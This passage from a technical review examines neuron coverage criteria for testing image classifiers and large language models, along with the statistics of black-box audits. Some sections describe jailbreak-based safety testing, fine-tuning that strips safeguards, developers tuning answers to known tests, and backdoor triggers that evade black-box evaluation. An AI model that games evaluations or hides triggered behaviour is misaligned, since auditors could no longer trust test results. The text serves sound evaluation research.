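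Most criteria did poorly even on adversarial examples. K-multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 with the share of adversarial inputs in only one of the 29 combinations of model and adversarial method, and strong neuron activation coverage in five. The density version of surprise coverage did much better, reaching that level on five of the nine models. But its results depended heavily on the upper limit that the tester sets for surprise, and no rule exists for choosing the right limit in advance. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the top tenth of values, the correlation for FGSM images fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5 and from 0.71 to -0.86 on ResNet-20.

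### Why adversarial inputs can raise coverage

Adversarial changes often push neuron activations outside the range seen in training. Boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage count these out-of-range activations, and surprise coverage measures distance from the training data. All three scores can therefore rise because an input is unusual, whether or not the model gets it wrong.

The small network from the first section shows that an input can raise coverage without being misclassified, and vice versa. The network should compute x1 - x2, and the sign of its output gives the class. Suppose the training data were (2, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2), (0, 3) and (4, 1). On these inputs, h1 and h2 range from 0 to 3, and h3 from 0 to 2. The input (4, 0) gives h1 an activation of 4, which raises boundary coverage. The network returns 6 instead of 4, but the class is still correct. The input (1.5,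 2.5) keeps all three neurons within their ranges, so boundary coverage doesn't change, but the network returns 1 instead of -1 and the class is wrong.

Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They altered 1,000 photographs with two adversarial methods, PGD and CW. PGD (projected gradient descent) repeats small steps like those of FGSM, while CW looks for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. They kept only the changes that left the prediction the same. The table shows how much each test set added to the score from the training data, for a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs.

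| Test set | Boundary coverage, percentage points | Distance surprise, new buckets | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary photographs | 0 | 146 | 1.03 |
| The same photographs with PGD changes meant to cause errors | 9.17 | 590 | 8.60 |
| 1,000 photographs with PGD changes, same prediction | 0 | 463 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 photographs with CW changes, same prediction | 3.33 | 0 | 0.13 |

The ordinary photographs added nothing to boundary coverage, although a model with just over 92% accuracy would misclassify several hundred of them. The 1,000 photographs with CW changes raised it by 3.33 points without changing any predictions. Surprise coverage had the same problem with PGD. A tester who saw either score rise could not tell whether the new inputs caused errors or were merely unusual.

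This also explains why results for adversarial inputs don't carry over to ordinary ones. An ordinary photograph that the model misclassifies, such as one of a cat that looks like a dog, may produce activations well within the training range. The model fails on it because it handles familiar features badly, and a criterion based on unfamiliar activations gives testers no reason to select it.

### Coverage as a guide for making tests

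A score that predicts faults poorly in random samples might still help a program search for failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Harel-Canada's team added a term to the PGD attack that rewards higher neuron coverage, and that the attack became worse at producing adversarial examples. The neuron term in DeepXplore had a similar drawback. These results show that activating more neurons doesn't reliably produce more failures, though the extra coverage may still have had some value, since a search with two goals usually sacrifices some of each. In 2026, BayesWarp found more failures than earlier tools while covering fewer neurons.

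Yang and colleagues repeated and extended another study from 2020, in which Yan and colleagues examined whether coverage helps developers improve a model. The study used DeepHunter, a fuzzer that alters images in nine ways, such as rotating, blurring or brightening them, and uses coverage to choose which altered images to keep. Yang and colleagues ran it on 13 combinations of model and dataset, including satellite images with a higher resolution than those in the original study.

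They split the training data into parts and altered the images in one part after another. They added the altered images that the model misclassified and that raised coverage to the training data, producing a series of training sets with increasing coverage. They retrained the original model on each set and measured the quality of the resulting models, mostly by robustness to adversarial examples. None of the quality measures improved steadily as coverage rose. Steady improvement is a demanding standard, since coverage could be a useful guide even if quality occasionally fell as coverage rose.

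In a second, more informative comparison, Yang and colleagues retrained models on two kinds of misclassified images, those that raised coverage and those that didn't. If coverage identified the more valuable failures, the first kind should have produced better models, but the models didn't differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures. The p-values, which give the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487. The lowest are close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, so a small difference may exist that the experiment couldn't detect.

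They then compared DeepHunter with two gradient-based methods, PGD and FGSM, which produced a significantly higher share of failures (p < 0.001). Losing access to gradients may therefore hinder a tester more than losing only coverage scores, at least when looking for adversarial failures.

The gradient-based methods can't fully replace DeepHunter, even though they produced a higher share of failures. Retraining on gradient-based examples did not fix the failures DeepHunter had found, and the retrained models were significantly less accurate on DeepHunter's tests. One possible reason was that DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, while the gradient-based methods only change pixel values. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting DeepHunter to changes such as brightness, contrast and noise, but gradient-based retraining was no better at fixing the failures this version found.

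DeepHunter therefore seems to find different faults from gradient-based methods. But coverage may not be the reason, because DeepHunter also chooses its changes at random. Comparing it with a version that makes the same random changes but ignores coverage would show how much the coverage score contributes. That version would also need no access to the model's activations.

### The defense of coverage

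Yuan and colleagues accept that the older criteria perform poorly, but they blame the way those criteria simplify activations, and they designed NLC to avoid that simplification.

In the table above, NLC was the only one of the three scores to rank the test sets as Yuan and colleagues expected. With NLC, the sets with unchanged predictions scored above zero but below the ordinary photographs, and the adversarial set scored highest. NLC also gave the expected ranking on two other classifiers. Neuron coverage and top-k coverage instead rose more for ordinary images than for adversarial ones.

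But these experiments tested NLC's ability to reveal faults on adversarial examples, so they don't show whether it would predict faults on ordinary inputs. Yuan and colleagues explain that activations outside the normal range also raise NLC, because they increase the variance. NLC could therefore have the same bias as boundary coverage, to a lesser degree. The control sets don't rule this out, because they contained 1,000 images instead of 10,000, and changes that leave a prediction the same may also be weaker than changes that alter it.

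The fuzzing results are better evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 test images for each of two ResNets and changed their brightness, position, texture and other properties. They used each criterion to choose which altered images to keep. Using NLC produced more failures, and a higher failure rate, than using any other criterion or making random changes. The random changes had no size limit, which should have made failures easier to produce. Still, the experiment counted failures, and many of them may share a cause.

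Another defense of coverage is that it measures exploration, which is useful even if it doesn't predict faults. In ordinary software, a test that runs a previously untested line is worth having even if the line is correct. Similarly, a tester could take low coverage as a sign that much of a model's behavior remains unexamined.

This defense requires coverage to rise when tests become more varied. NLC met this requirement on several kinds of model. Yuan and colleagues measured it on a network that judges film reviews. It rose by 1,280 for 17,500 genuine reviews, but by only 133 for a set ten times as large that they made by shuffling the words of 100 reviews. NLC also correctly ranked five sets of inputs to BigGAN, an image generator, by how many classes and how many inputs per class they contained. Most older criteria gave higher scores to larger sets, regardless of variety.

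Aghababaeyan and colleagues found little connection between the older coverage criteria and geometric diversity. Only 13 of 175 correlations were positive and significant. Coverage might measure a kind of variety that VGG-16 doesn't capture, but nobody has shown that tests with more of this variety reveal more faults.

Evidence against coverage does not count against every method that reads activations. The selection method by Huang and colleagues, for example, uses activations without measuring coverage.

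### An experiment that could settle the question

Each existing study has an important limitation. Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults, but they used the same features to identify faults and to measure diversity. Chen and colleagues used many test sets but counted failures rather than faults. Yuan and colleagues tested a better criterion, but mostly on adversarial examples.

A more decisive experiment would define faults independently of the methods being compared. Researchers could plant them, for example by labeling every crossed 7 in the training data as a 1. The trained model should then misclassify crossed 7s for a known reason. If researchers planted 50 faults of different kinds, they could count how many a test set reveals without relying on VGG-16, the tested model's activations or a clustering algorithm. Planted faults may differ from accidental ones, so people should also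 sort a sample of ordinary failures by their apparent cause.

The test images should be ordinary, and the models should be about as accurate as those developers release. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used digit classifiers as inaccurate as those in the DeepGD experiment, and this inaccuracy makes failures unusually easy to find.

Every method should also have the same budget for labeling and computing. Chen and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to compute the density version of surprise coverage for 1,000 images on an ImageNet ResNet-50, and about 54 minutes for the distance version. A simpler method could use the time it saves to examine more images.

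The researchers should preregister the experiment by publishing the models, criteria, settings and analysis before they see any results. A single change to the upper limit for surprise moved one correlation from 0.71 to -0.86. With so many settings, someone who chose them after seeing the results could make almost any criterion look good. The researchers should also use several hundred test sets per comparison, because the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.25 with 60 sets and about 0.09 with 500.

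For someone testing a closed model, the most useful comparison would start with methods that need no internal access, such as choosing varied inputs about which the model is least certain, then add a coverage criterion and count the extra faults found. Byun and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that adding coverage to uncertainty lowered the share of tests that revealed failures. They counted failures rather than distinct faults, so the lost failures may have been repeats of the same few faults. Repeating the comparison with planted faults would show whether they were.

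## Is coverage useful for testing large language models?

Most experiments so far have used image classifiers. Large language models differ from these classifiers in how a tester can change the inputs, how many neurons they have, how hard their answers are to judge, and how often their owners keep the weights private.

### What changes when the model works with text

Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a tester with the weights can compute a gradient for those numbers. A short step along the gradient usually ends at a point that belongs to no token. Suppose "good" has the numbers (1, 0) and "great" has (2, 1). A step from "good" to (1.3, 0.2) is still closest to "good", so the text stays the same. A step long enough to reach another word may be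 too long to predict its effect from the gradient. Many tools therefore change text by swapping in synonyms, adding typing errors or having another language model write new prompts.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on other tokens, and a feed-forward part made of ordinary neurons. A Llama model with 7 billion weights has about 745,000 neurons if we count the outputs of both parts, compared with the 27,560 that Yuan and colleagues counted in the image classifier ResNet-50. NeuraL Coverage (NLC), their covariance-based criterion, stores a number for every pair of neurons in a layer, which takes about 15.5 gigabytes for the Llama model's inner feed-forward neurons alone. The model also produces new activations for every token, so the tester has to decide how to combine them.

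Free-form answers make failures harder to count. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *AcTracer* that two correct answers can share almost no wording, so comparing an answer with a reference text is unreliable. People judge answers better but slowly. Another language model can judge them faster, but its judgments can be biased and inconsistent.

Many of the leading models are available only as services, so experiments on activations have to use open models.

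### Neuron coverage on transformers

In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven criteria: neuron, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, two versions of NLC, and causality-aware coverage. The last measures the share of connections between neurons for which the test data reveal a real influence. Ren and colleagues left out neuron path coverage and DeepImportance because both need relevance propagation, which they consider impractical for large language models.

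The paper's tables list six models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama) and six datasets, although its introduction mentions five models and four tasks. Four of the datasets are for classification, such as sorting news by topic, and the other two are for translation and summarization. None of the tasks resembles a long conversation with an assistant.

Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activations over all tokens, which makes the calculation manageable but can hide brief activity. A neuron that outputs 2 on one token and 0 on the other 19 averages 0.1, below their lowest threshold of 0.25.

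The first experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. It used 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and two altered sets of the same size made from them. Both sets contained typing errors or word changes, which left the model's predictions the same in one set and made them wrong in the other. The experiment measured how much coverage rose when each set was added to the original texts. The table averages the results over the three kinds of transformer in the study, and one point equals 0.01 on each score's scale.

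| Criterion | Rise from noisy texts | Rise from erroneous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Boundary coverage | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Strong activation coverage | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| NLC | -2.0 | -1.8 |
| NLC, accepting only updates that raise it | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Most of the rise in coverage came from adding unfamiliar text, whether or not the model got it wrong. The extra rise from errors is 0.32% in the paper's main finding, 0.28% in its running text, and an average of 0.23 points in its results table. On any of these figures, a tester who sees coverage rise learns almost nothing about whether the new tests cause errors. The difference is probably real, since 16 of 26 significance tests detected it, but it is too small to be useful. Causality-aware coverage has the largest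 relative difference and may deserve a closer look, although its scores were all below 0.04.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 genuine texts with two sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them, one the same size and one larger. They expected the genuine texts to score highest and the smaller set of altered texts lowest. By their count, this happened in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion setting on classification tasks, though the printed scores don't show this order in one of the 26. With generation tasks included, the count is 44 of 55 (the paper misprints the 55 as 56).

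The comparison between the genuine texts and the larger set of copies is more informative, because a criterion that only rewards quantity would rank the copies higher. The genuine texts scored higher in 30 of the 33 classification cases, and two of the three exceptions were ties in which neuron coverage had already reached about 100%. NLC's low success rate in this experiment is misleading, because it nearly always ranked the genuine texts first. Its failures were mostly in how it ordered the two sets of copies, which matters little because both sets came from the same few texts.

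A second test of variety compared coverage on 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. This shows that the criteria respond to a mix of classes, but a tester can check that mix by counting labels, without reading activations.

Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer. The fuzzer started with 1,000 texts, altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words, and kept the altered texts that raised coverage. Each version of the fuzzer generated 10,000 texts.

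| Guidance | Share of texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None | 15.89% |
| Neuron coverage | 16.04% |
| Boundary coverage | 18.15% |
| Strong activation coverage | 18.01% |
| All three | 20.45% |

The combined gain is therefore 4.56 percentage points, as the abstract reports, not the 3.35% given in the introduction. Plain neuron coverage added only 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. The combined gain is large enough to matter, but it counts failures, not faults. A fuzzer without guidance would need about 2,900 more texts to find as many failures. The paper reports that the combined guidance takes about 265 seconds, so random testing would do equally well if it could run 11 extra texts per second in that time.

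For translation and summarization, the combined guidance lowered the models' BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes. The combined guidance took over two hours. A lower BLEU score is weaker evidence of failure than a misclassification, since a good translation can use different words from the reference.

### RACC: coverage of safety-related directions

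One response to these results is that most neurons have nothing to do with the failures a tester is looking for. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, make this argument about safety testing, where the tester wants to know whether a model will answer harmful requests that it should refuse. They object that neuron criteria cost too much on large models and also count activity unrelated to safety. RACC replaces the neurons with 64 directions in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer:

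1. Run 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over categories of harm, and record the hidden states at four middle layers.
2. At each layer, use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which these hidden states vary most.
3. Give every test prompt a score on each direction.
4. Compute coverage from the scores, and average it over the four layers.

The score in step 3 is

score on direction j = (direction j) · (hidden state of the prompt - average hidden state of the 100 prompts)

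where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, the average was (1, 1) and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with hidden state (6, 6) would score 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. With the threshold at 5, as in the experiments, the prompt covers that direction.

Three of RACC's six criteria adapt neuron, top-k and k-multisection coverage to directions. The other three measure combinations of directions, such as the share of pairs that are active together in at least one prompt. With 64 directions there are 2,016 pairs, and a prompt that activates 24 directions covers 276 of them, or 13.7%.

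Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three open models with about 7 billion weights each, using two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. They added different kinds of prompts to a test set and compared the average change in the six RACC criteria with the average change in five neuron criteria.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
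|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Paraphrases of existing prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Prompts that got a harmful answer | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC ranked the four kinds of prompt on both collections in the order a safety tester would want, while the neuron criteria rose most for harmless prompts. The average increase overstates how much the neuron criteria responded, because some of them started from very low scores. For instance, top-k coverage on ORBench began at about 5% and rose by 83%, while plain neuron coverage was already at 100%.

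The results are weaker for finding failures. Successful attacks raised RACC only 1.9 percentage points more than other harmful prompts did on SorryBench, and 6.9 points more on ORBench. RACC's clearest advantage is in ignoring harmless prompts, which a tester could also remove with a text filter.

RACC also helped to choose tests from a pool in which half the prompts were harmless or paraphrased. When Wei and colleagues selected half of the pool, 70% of the prompts RACC picked from SorryBench were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria. Random selection would average 50%, so the neuron criteria did worse than chance. In another pool, where 70% of the attacks had failed, RACC's first half contained about 110 successful attacks, compared with 89 for the neuron criteria.

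The method's main limitation is that the tester chooses the 100 harmful prompts in advance. In one experiment, test prompts from categories missing from that set had 25% lower coverage than prompts from categories in it. Prompts that test a kind of harm the tester didn't think to include may therefore add little coverage.

It is also uncertain how closely the directions correspond to safety, because they show how harmful prompts differ from one another, which may include differences in topic or phrasing. Wei and colleagues found clear themes, such as deception and violence, in the five directions they describe. But the prompt that increased coverage the most under the pair criterion was a harmless question about how user data is protected from hackers.

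RACC does address the objection about computation, since it needs only forward passes and a small set of prompts. It worked similarly on a model with 13 billion weights, but Wei and colleagues leave open whether it works on much larger models and closed services. They also compared RACC only with neuron criteria, so it is unclear whether RACC beats a method that examines only the text of the prompts.

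### LeCov and AcTracer

Work on coverage for transformer language models appeared two years before the study by Ren and colleagues, which they describe as the first to examine traditional neuron coverage on these models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) examined coverage using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) proposed nine criteria in *LeCov*: four for attention, three for neurons and two for the model's uncertainty. Tests guided by these criteria produced untruthful or toxic answers 76% of the time on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2, compared with 57% for the baseline methods. On Vicuna, another open model, the rates were 49% and 43%.

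The two uncertainty criteria use only the probabilities of output tokens, so they could run on a service that returns enough of these probabilities. But their results were inconsistent. When Xie and colleagues used them to choose tests for Llama 2, the likelihood-based criterion did better than random choice on one set of questions and worse on two others.

AcTracer instead uses activations to estimate a model's overall accuracy from a small number of labeled answers. It groups prompts by the hidden state at one middle layer, then uses the model's confidence to pick a representative sample from each group. Huang and colleagues report that its estimates were the most accurate in 26 of 32 settings. AcTracer beat a method based only on output confidence in 28 of the 32, though sometimes by very little, and had the same record against a method that compared only the text of the answers. Hidden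 states can therefore be useful even if coverage scores are not.

### Measuring coverage through a service

A tester who can only send prompts can still measure how varied they are, for example by using a separate open language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two embeddings shows how different the prompts are. The embeddings are used in the same way as VGG-16's features were for images.

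*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) tests a method that repeatedly picks the input furthest from those already tried. It evaluates the method against actual failures of two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with a gap for each new input. One version of the method measures distance only from inputs that the model answered correctly, so it can return to areas where the model fails.

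They compared embeddings with normalized compression distance, which is based on file compression. The score in the table measures how early each method finds the failures. Higher is better, and random order scores about 50.

| Task | Compression distance | Embedding distance | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 82.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.9 | 39.1 | 49.2 |
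| Adjective order | 64.6 | 36.5 | 48.8 |
| Arithmetic | 53.2 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| Logic puzzles with three objects | 35.6 | 45.5 | 49.9 |

Across all templates, compression distance improved the score by a modest average of 7.24%, or between three and four points. On some tasks, choosing varied inputs was worse than choosing at random. Testers can't predict from these results which distance will suit a new task. Still, compression distance needs no model, and it worked better here than on images, where it could barely distinguish varied test sets from repetitive ones.

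Another approach is to describe prompts by their features, such as topic, politeness and number of spelling mistakes, and count the combinations that the tests cover. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, explain why this soon becomes impractical. Eight features with five values each have 390,625 combinations, which would take more than 22 days to test at five seconds each. Counting combinations of only three features at a time, as Dola and colleagues did for images, would reduce the total to 7,000. Each test covers 56 of these, so a few hundred well-chosen tests could cover them all.

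Sorokin and colleagues compared random and combinatorial testing with a search that recombines the features of prompts that got poor answers. They ran over a million tests on five systems, which handled safety questions, navigation requests and car controls. The search found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all of the 18 configurations. When it also rewarded prompts whose embeddings were far from those of earlier failures, it found fewer failures but more types of failure on all five systems.

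This experiment is the best evidence that measuring variety helps to test a language model through queries. But it used the variety measure together with a score for the quality of each answer, so it does not show that varied prompts are enough on their own.

The number of failure clusters does not reliably measure how diverse a model's failures are, because more failures will usually form more clusters even if the weaknesses behind them are no more varied. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated search for failures, reports a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and the number of clusters found, and treats this as a sign that the number of clusters measures diversity. A fairer comparison would cluster the same number of failures from each model.

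A tester could also ask the model the same question several times and see how much the answers differ. Suppose ten answers fall into three groups by meaning, of sizes seven, two and one. The Gini score, which measures a classifier's uncertainty, would be 1 - 0.7² - 0.2² - 0.1² = 0.46. Prompts with high scores might be worth checking first, and the number of different answers across a test set could serve as a rough coverage score.

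There seems to be no published test of this as a coverage measure. Yoon and colleagues ran each prompt several times, but only to decide whether the model usually got it right. Repetition multiplies the number of queries, and it cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Open-ended requests also need a different standard, because ten different poems on the same subject may all be good.

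## What can queries alone establish about a released model?

A tester who can only send queries can find a model's errors one at a time. An audit is a structured check of whether a system meets set criteria, and customers and regulators usually want it to support conclusions about answers nobody has checked, which is harder than finding individual errors. Two papers from 2024 differ on how much access an auditor needs.

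### Two positions on access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone are not enough to audit a model properly. A model accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. Auditors can't separately test parts of a system, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers, and they learn little about why the model fails. Developers who know the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

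Gradients let auditors search for failures more efficiently. Fine-tuning, or further training, lets them look for abilities that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a language model's safeguards. Activations can show what information a model holds. If an auditor suspects that a language model adapts its answers to the user's politics, queries can produce examples of this but can't rule it out. The auditor would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't do this if a classifier could not tell from the model's activations whether the user was liberal or conservative.

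The paper reviews other researchers' experiments and reports no new ones, and some of that evidence supports both sides. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on open models. These attacks show that gradients are useful, but not that an auditor needs the closed model's own gradients. Casper and colleagues also accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. The two kinds of attack find different failures, since black-box methods often produce natural-sounding prompts and gradient searches often produce gibberish.

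Developers worry that deeper access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose several ways to provide it without handing over the weights:

- The developer runs the auditor's programs on the model through a remote interface and returns the results. Someone has to settle disputes over requests, because certain internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.
- The auditor gets full access to a mock version of the model, writes tests for it, and submits them to run on the real one.
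- The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- Contracts and laws impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

They would also give auditors documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

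Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for any audit. Knowing the training data, the training procedure, or the model's structure without its weights is not enough to determine how the finished model behaves, because the same data or code can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Queries test the model that people will use. The auditor can run them before release and reuse them after the developer changes the architecture, without needing access to trade secrets or private data. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

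The papers conflict less than this suggests. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient and, citing Casper and colleagues, that deeper access can be more informative. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deeper access as well as queries. Both papers count access to log-probabilities as more than black-box access, so they define "black box" more narrowly than Guo and colleagues' survey does.

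They differ mainly on how to decide what else an auditor needs. Casper and colleagues recommend more access whenever more scrutiny is desirable. Cen and Alur would first define the property to be tested, then work out what evidence could show whether the model has it. Their main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns the rates at which a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. An auditor with suitable data on applicants can estimate those rates from the tool's answers, so access to the weights would add little.

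### A bound on the failure rate

According to Casper and colleagues, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. Testers can get a useful guarantee by assuming only that the test inputs are an independent random sample of the inputs the model receives in use.

If the model fails on a share p of those inputs, the chance that n random tests all get correct answers is (1 - p)^n. With p at 0.001 and n at 3,000, the chance is 0.0497. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1% or higher, such a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty. For other sample sizes,

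upper bound on the failure rate after no failures ≈ 3 / n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The method still works when a few tests fail. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

The calculation needs no access to the model's internals, so it works even for a service that returns only text. At the price assumed earlier, $1 per 1,000 queries, the test would cost $3. Judging the answers would cost far more, since 3,000 labels is six times the largest labeling budget in the DeepGD experiments. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

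Queries alone cannot practically establish that a model's failure rate is very low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail? (2026)* calculates that certifying a rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. Kaur examined eight test suites for AI models, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 items needed to support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Even 0.1% may be too high for a popular service, where a million queries a day could produce up to 1,000 failures.

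No coverage percentage gives a bound of this kind. Take the small network from the first section, which should compute x1 - x2, and suppose only the sign of its output matters. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2.5, 1.5) activate all three neurons, and the network gets every sign right, so coverage is 100% with no failures. But the network gets the sign wrong at (1.5, 2.5), so its failure rate in use could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how often users send inputs like that one. Conversely, if users only send inputs where x1 + x2 is 3 or less, 3,000 random tests would correctly support a bound of 0.1%, although coverage would never exceed 2/3.

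### When the bound lapses

The bound does not hold if a coverage tool chooses the inputs. Suppose real inputs fall into 100 kinds, and the tool picks 30 of each, 3,000 in all. One kind makes up half of real use, and the model fails on 2% of that kind and nowhere else. The real failure rate is then 1%, ten times the bound. Yet the model has a 55% chance of passing all 30 tests of that kind. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 1,500 inputs of that kind and about 30 failures. A tester who wants both a bound and a search for unusual faults should therefore use two test sets, one sampled at random and one chosen by the tool.

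Published benchmarks have the same weakness. Kaur compared two collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still be good tests of deliberate misuse, but a clean result on them sets no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

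Computing the bound requires no access to the model's internals, but it does require typical inputs, which an outsider may not know because the provider holds the usage records. A company that buys the service for its own customers can sample their requests and needs a bound only for those requests. It has to test again if the requests change, for example because the product launches in another country.

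The tests also have to be independent. If 3,000 prompts come from 300 templates, with ten prompts each, a failure on one prompt makes failures on its siblings more likely. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m - 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.19%. Kaur notes that the correction is approximate. The effective sample size would shrink far more for a fuzzer's thousands of altered copies of one photograph.

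The tester should also be clear about what counts as one test. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 report, which states that the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but counted prompts rather than responses, so a reader can't calculate how often a single response is harmful.

We can infer little about repeated attempts from a bound on a single attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task and fails all ten tests at each one. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that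 the agent does no better at any milestone in real use than in the tests.

Finally, the bound applies only to the version that the tester queried. A downloaded file stays the same until someone replaces it, but a provider can change the model behind a service without telling anyone. The tester can watch for this by sending the same set of inputs at intervals. A set of 300 random inputs has a 95% chance of detecting an update that changes the answers to 1% of inputs, but only a 3% chance if the update changes one answer in 10,000.

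Sending all 3,000 original inputs again is better. If every answer is the same as before, every answer is still correct, and the bound applies to the new version without any new labels. The bound no longer applies if the provider trained the new version on the tester's queries, because the inputs are then no longer a fair sample. If answers vary at random, the tester also has to check any new wording. Cen and Alur warn that error rates add up when auditors test repeatedly or for many properties. With 20 independent tests at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one wrong conclusion can reach 64%.

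### What queries can miss

A failure that depends on a rare condition can escape thousands of tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests contain almost no snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. The paper compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on inputs with some trigger, such as snow. It proves that, for at least one of the two models, any estimate of the average harm in use must have an expected error of at least

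(δ × L / 4) × (1 - ε)^m

Here ε is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ is the share of inputs in actual use that contain it, m is the number of tests, and L is the extra harm per triggered input on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose snow appears in one of every 10,000 test images but in half of the images the car encounters in use, and the unsafe model always fails in snow. In 1,000 tests, the chance of seeing no snow is 90%. Without snow, the two models give identical answers, so the tester has to make the same estimate for both. But their failure rates in use are 0% and 50%, so any single estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points on average across the two models. Allowing for the 10% chance of seeing snow, the expected error is at least 23 points. The theorem's formula gives a looser lower bound of 11 points.

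The theorem doesn't contradict the 0.1% bound, because the error comes from the difference between the test images and those encountered in use. If the tester had sampled five images from real driving, the probability that at least one included snow would have been 97%.

Random sampling still misses triggers that are also rare in use. A trigger in one of every million inputs has a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests. Missing it may be acceptable if the result is an occasional mislabeled photograph, but not if the trigger is a backdoor, because an attacker who knows it can send it at will. Srivastava also proves that choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help if the trigger inputs are scattered at random. This is a worst case, and Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. A trigger such as snow isn't scattered at random, so a tester who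 thinks of it can test for it.

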